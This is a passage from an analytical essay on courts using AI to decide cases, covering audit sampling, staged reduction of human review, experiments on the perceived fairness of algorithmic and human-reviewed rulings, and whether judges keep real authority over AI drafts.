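The drafts were chosen for review by lot, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared them in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court overturned the board. The estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

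The more likely explanation is what the attorneys counted as an error. The board used their findings to report its accuracy to Congress, and for more than a decade the figure was between 91% and 95%. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the attorneys judged the drafts very deferentially. When they found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case still came back to the board nearly three-fourths of the time. Veterans with strong grounds are more likely to appeal, so this is not the board's overall error rate, but it does suggest that the attorneys and the higher court defined error very differently.

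The board decided about 50,000 cases a year, so even a 5% sample meant 2,500 files, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. But the resulting figure measured the wrong thing. David Ames, who had run the review office and later helped write the study, called it "an essentially arbitrary number".

A court that audits an AI could make the same mistake, especially if it had recommended buying the system. The auditors should answer to somebody who gains nothing from a high score, and the court should regularly compare their findings with what happens on appeal. They should also look for the causes of errors. GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit agency, found that the board still checks a random sample of drafts each month but hasn't fully assessed why its common errors occur. Finding causes matters more for an AI, because a single one may produce hundreds of wrong rulings and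 the court can often remove it.

### Loosening the checks in stages

A court could begin by checking every AI decision and move to checking a sample as it gains confidence. Utah is trying this in medicine with a pilot, begun in October 2026, that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

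If the first 100 prescriptions contain no mistake, the physicians can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, that limit falls to 0.6%. That may be enough for acne, since the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. For evictions, an error rate of 0.6% would mean that up to 60 families in every 10,000 wrongly lost or kept a home.

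The weekly sample can miss rare faults for years. A physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would need 150 weeks, almost three years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times. A court that copied the schedule should return to checking every case whenever the supplier changes the model or the sample contains more errors than expected.

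## Would people accept decisions made this way?

Even if years of published audits showed that a court's AI rarely made errors, people might not accept its rulings, and it might have no right to make them. Surveys and experiments can test whether people would accept the rulings, but not whether the AI has the right to make them.

Surveys suggest that many people dislike the idea of automated justice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, and 42% found it acceptable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which people saw using AI to decide legal cases as risky and of limited benefit. Such surveys don't show which safeguards would change people's minds, but experiments that vary one safeguard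 at a time can.

### John Smith loses his case

The best-known experiments are in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In September 2020, the researchers gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, and the seller's terms send the dispute to arbitration. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter after waving a gun at a bank teller, who had a fatal heart attack. John loses in every story, so he gets no refund, stays in jail until trial or receives the maximum sentence of 15 years.

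The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was easy to follow, it worked like a flowchart that John could retrace. Participants rated how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7.

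On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments. The table shows average ratings from the second experiment, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
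|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if human judges don't improve too, because a judge who offers both is still rated fairer than an algorithm that does. Offsetting is therefore most promising where people now get neither, as in many default judgments, although debtors who never answer a lawsuit are unlikely to attend a hearing before an algorithm.

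The gap was about the same size in all three stories, even when ten years in prison were at stake. The type of case made a bigger difference than the type of judge. A human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored about 3.6, while an algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years scored about 4.4. The camera case may have scored lower because participants believed John about the smudge, or disliked arbitration that the seller had imposed on him.

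In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to make his case explained only 2%. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling that somebody has listened to your argument, but these results give little support to that as the reason for the gap. The percentages depend on strong, untestable assumptions, so they are only suggestive. If they are roughly right, a court could narrow the gap by publishing audited error rates. A general assurance of accuracy is probably not enough, since participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate.

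The participants were also judging a stranger's case, and people who have just lost their own may react differently. In an experiment by Pfeuffer with 929 people, a favorable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people thought an AI's decision was fair. That experiment was about allocating resources, but it suggests that people who lose in court may resent the ruling whether a judge or an AI makes it.

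### A brief look from a human

The 2022 experiments compared an algorithm with a human, but most courts that use AI combine the two. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 people rate rulings on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Each ruling came from a human alone, from an algorithm alone, or from a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Giving a human the final say eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human hardly examined the recommendation. In a 264-person experiment reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants likewise viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

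This is convenient for courts that want to use AI, but Chen and colleagues warn that a court could make a badly flawed algorithm acceptable by adding a person who does almost nothing, which they call "human-washing".

Other experiments suggest that the amount of human work does matter. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of decision procedures in policing, school admissions and refugee settlement. People gave the highest ratings when an official used an algorithm but always analyzed the case as well, and the lowest when the algorithm decided alone. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that their 1,800 participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate than judges who used AI. The studies'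 results may differ partly because they asked different questions, since a person can think a procedure is fair and still think less of a judge who relies on software.

Responses also differ by race. Black participants in the study by Fine and colleagues trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, giving a human the final say closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservatives but only partly for Black liberals. People who expect human judges to treat them unfairly have less reason to be reassured by a human's involvement. A court that serves them might earn more trust by showing that its error rates are the same for every group.

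None of these experiments tested an AI ruling that takes effect at once but can be appealed to a human, or a decision by a mixed panel. If a judge's brief review is enough for people to accept a ruling, the promise of an appeal might be too. But a loser who has to file papers and pay $75 to reach a human may not find that promise enough. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving four groups different versions of John Smith's story, in which the decision comes from an AI alone, an AI with a judge's signature, an AI with a free appeal to a human, or a panel with two human votes.

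### What would a right to a human judge require?

Public acceptance does not give anyone the right to decide. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human") describes growing support for the view that only a human has the right to decide, at least when the decision is final. But the versions of the right to be judged by a human that he cites would require different things of a court.

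The United Nations' expert on judicial independence, Margaret Satterthwaite, has said that a fair tribunal "requires access to a human judge". A free appeal from an AI to a human might satisfy that. Farooqui would have human judges make or supervise every final decision, which would allow an AI to write drafts if the supervision was real. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, wants a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings" and would forbid judges to delegate even part of a decision. This would rule out an AI that decides first, and probably one that drafts rulings. Which version makes sense depends partly on what the human is supposed to provide.

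One reason people might accept AI decisions reviewed by a judge is that the judge can be held accountable. A tenant evicted by a human judge knows who decided her case, and can appeal or complain. A judge who signs an AI's decision provides this accountability only if the judge has read the file. Otherwise, as Green objects, the tenant can blame the judge only for a decision the judge didn't make. An appeal is better, because the judge who hears it has to reach and defend an independent decision.

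Another argument for human involvement is dignity. Farooqui cites Zou and Lefley, two legal scholars who argue that respect for litigants includes being heard by a human. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, says that legal procedures treat people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". A human signature on an AI's eviction decision doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has listened to the tenant. A mixed panel with a human majority can meet it if the humans hold a hearing, and so can an appeal that starts again with a new hearing. Much of what human courts do now also fails this standard, including evictions that a clerk approves without a hearing. A court that took the argument seriously would use the time AI saved to listen to litigants.

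### Mercy and conscience

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI should never replace human judges because it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings". Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* also reports his prediction that people will accept an unfavorable decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. The experiments support that prediction when an algorithm decides alone, but much less when a judge has the final say, even if her review is cursory.

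Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* makes a related argument about conscience, the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. Conscience rarely matters in ordinary cases, but a case that looks routine can suddenly require it, so a court can't reliably identify these cases at filing. For example, nobody would have known in advance that conscience would matter in the case of the tenant whose claim failed under a strict 14-day rule because her hot water came back for one day.

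A judge who signs 40 eviction orders in a morning is unlikely to notice an individual tenant. An appeal would help if the eviction were put on hold until the appeal was decided, and a human majority on a mixed panel would help if the judges read the file. A cheaper option is to let the tenant ask for a human at any point and to delay the eviction until a judge has reviewed the case.

The judge also has to notice the facts that call for mercy. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks ask how AI assistance may affect a judge's ability to notice and value the important facts of a case (Legal Theory Blog, *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight*, 2026). If an AI's summary leaves out that the tenant has a newborn baby, a judge who relies on it can't consider the baby when deciding whether to show mercy. She should therefore hear from the tenant before she reads the summary.

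Judges also show mercy unevenly. The defendant's character swayed the judges in the war-crimes experiment, but none of them said so. A judge who makes an exception should have to explain why, so that the next tenant can ask for the same exception.

### Whose values, and whose machine?

Judges also have a public role. In *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Appleby (2026) calls them "key constitutional actors". Their authority comes from an office that the public created and fills, directly or through elected officials. Paar (2026) argues that making room for AI judges would require "a radical reconceptualization of the judiciary's role in democratic societies".

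Public authority matters most where the law leaves a choice between values. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) lists three kinds of case in which judges have to make such choices: those involving facts the law did not anticipate, those that depend on a vague standard, and those that require weighing things with no common measure. Deciding whether 20 days without hot water is a "serious defect" means applying a vague standard. Counting 30 days to return a deposit normally involves no such choice. The need for public authority would be largely met, without a human in every case, if human judges decided the open questions, for example at a full-court hearing, and an AI applied their answers.

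Another concern is independence. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, learned from a newspaper in March 2026 that an AI pilot program was helping judges write rulings. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), he responds to concerns about judicial independence, transparency and the role of human judgment. Farooqui cites the legal scholar Marcin Górski, who argues that an algorithmic court could never be truly independent because it lacks a human judge's conscience and autonomy. An AI also remains a tool of the people who design and train it.

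Requiring a judge to sign each AI-drafted decision gives little protection against a supplier that changes how the AI decides. Suppose a software update raised landlords' share of wins from 50% to 53% across 10,000 cases. About 300 results would change, but each draft could still look normal to the judge who signed it. Appeals would help only the tenants who appealed, and a human majority on a mixed panel would block the change only if the judges decided before seeing the AI's vote. It would be better for the court to control the software, test every new version and be able to change suppliers. Governments appoint and pay human judges, but secure terms and salaries protect the judges' independence. The court's control over the software would similarly protect an AI's decisions from its supplier's influence.

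### The case for a well-tested machine

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argued in 2020 that there is no absolute or inherent right to a human decision, according to Hietsch's summary in *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*. Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine would usually protect people better. Chen and colleagues quote his view that human judges' discretion "has had dismaying and socially destructive effects".

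Suppose an AI wrongly evicts 2 tenants in 100 and the local judges wrongly evict 7. Guaranteeing a tenant a human judge would more than triple her risk of wrongful eviction. Under Huq's approach, she could instead demand to know how well the AI had performed in cases like hers, and challenge it if the tests were poor. Neither a signature nor an appeal would be essential. But this right depends on the quality of the tests, so it would help her more in the dispute over her cash payment than in the one over her hot water.

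Volokh also cares about results and asks only that AI judges be "at least as fair as human judges". If experts compared rulings without knowing who or what wrote them, and found the AI's as merciful as the human judges', he would not mind that the AI felt nothing.

Zoe McCallum wrote in a November 2026 article that she would rather be judged by a robot. One of her reasons, according to Downes (2026) in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, is that an AI's judgment doesn't vary with the time of day. Downes accepts that humans are far more biased, but says that being judged by a machine still doesn't feel right. He thinks people sense things about one another that they can't put into words. This is a weak reason to prefer human judges unless it makes their rulings better, and a blind comparison with AI rulings should eventually show whether it does.

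However, accuracy doesn't give an AI public authority or make it answerable to the tenant. Huq and Volokh are most persuasive about routine disputes under clear rules, where litigants mainly want accuracy, and less persuasive about cases where the ruling is itself a choice between public values.

### When the less accurate design is more popular

Suppose the small-claims court can decide its 10,000 cases in three ways. A tested AI deciding alone makes 200 mistakes, overworked judges without AI make 700, and judges who glance at the AI's drafts and sign nearly all of them make about 200. If the public reacted as participants did in the 2026 experiments, it would see little difference in fairness between the two options with judges. It would consider the AI alone less fair than either, and would prefer even the judges without AI, who make 500 more mistakes.

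Adding the signature takes little effort and makes the AI more acceptable, but it would also make an AI that made 1,000 mistakes more acceptable.

Letting judges overrule an algorithm can make the results worse, even when people think it is fairer. In the study of bail by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, yet participants in the 2026 experiments thought bail decisions were fairer when a human had the final say. In other cases, the design people consider fairer can also be the more accurate one. The law students who checked debt cases in Los Angeles did better with the AI than without it, and they read the files themselves, much like the officials whom participants rated fairest in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach.

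People sometimes prefer a machine to a human decision-maker. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. In another study they cite, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members. These preferences don't show that the machine was more accurate, and people could favor a poor AI in court because they dislike the judges.

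A court has to consider acceptance as well as accuracy when it chooses a design, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Suppose an AI reduces wrong rulings from 300 to 200, but 2% of the 6,000 losing defendants who would have paid now refuse. Then 100 fewer people get a wrong ruling, but 120 winners don't get their money. The 2% is a guess, because these experiments measured how fair people thought the decisions were, not whether people paid.

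### Real authority or its appearance?

A judge who rarely changes an AI's drafts may be careful or inattentive. In Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), law professor Thomas Smith describes a third possibility, in which the AI's advice is reliably better than her own judgment and she has good reason to follow it each time. But following it over a career may weaken the abilities she would need to control the AI. Smith thinks the risk grows when an institution requires reasons only from people who depart from the advice. Telling judges to be braver won't help, because each decision to follow the AI was sensible.

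*Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) concludes that overseeing high-risk AI systems is too big a task for the judges who use them to handle alone. A court should therefore check how much authority its judges have in practice and publish the results.

- How often judges disagree with the AI when they decide without seeing its draft, and how often they change a draft they have seen.
- How many planted errors they catch, and how many good drafts they make worse.
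- How long they spend on a file, compared with its length.
- How often each judge departs from the AI, and whether doing so takes longer or counts against her.

The most revealing comparison is between decisions judges make with and without seeing the AI's drafts. Suppose judges decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases without seeing the drafts and reach a different result from the AI in 8% of them. In another 1,000 randomly chosen cases, they see the drafts and change the result in 1%. Seven out of eight disagreements have disappeared, so the AI is deciding most of the cases in which a judge working without the draft would have disagreed with it. At half an hour each, the 1,000 decisions made without drafts would take 500 hours.

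The judge in Dane County did much better on this measure, since about four-fifths of the disagreement with the risk score remained. This is evidence that the judge had real authority, though it doesn't show that the judge used it well. If most of the judges' disagreements with an AI are mistakes, removing them makes the court more accurate. In that case, the court should publish that finding too and admit that the AI is making the decisions.

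Publishing the figures may not change public opinion, since people in the 2026 experiments hardly distinguished between careful and minimal review. But if the figures showed that a court's judges almost never exercised their own judgment, a higher court could still use them as grounds to treat those judges' rulings as the AI's and decide the appeals afresh.
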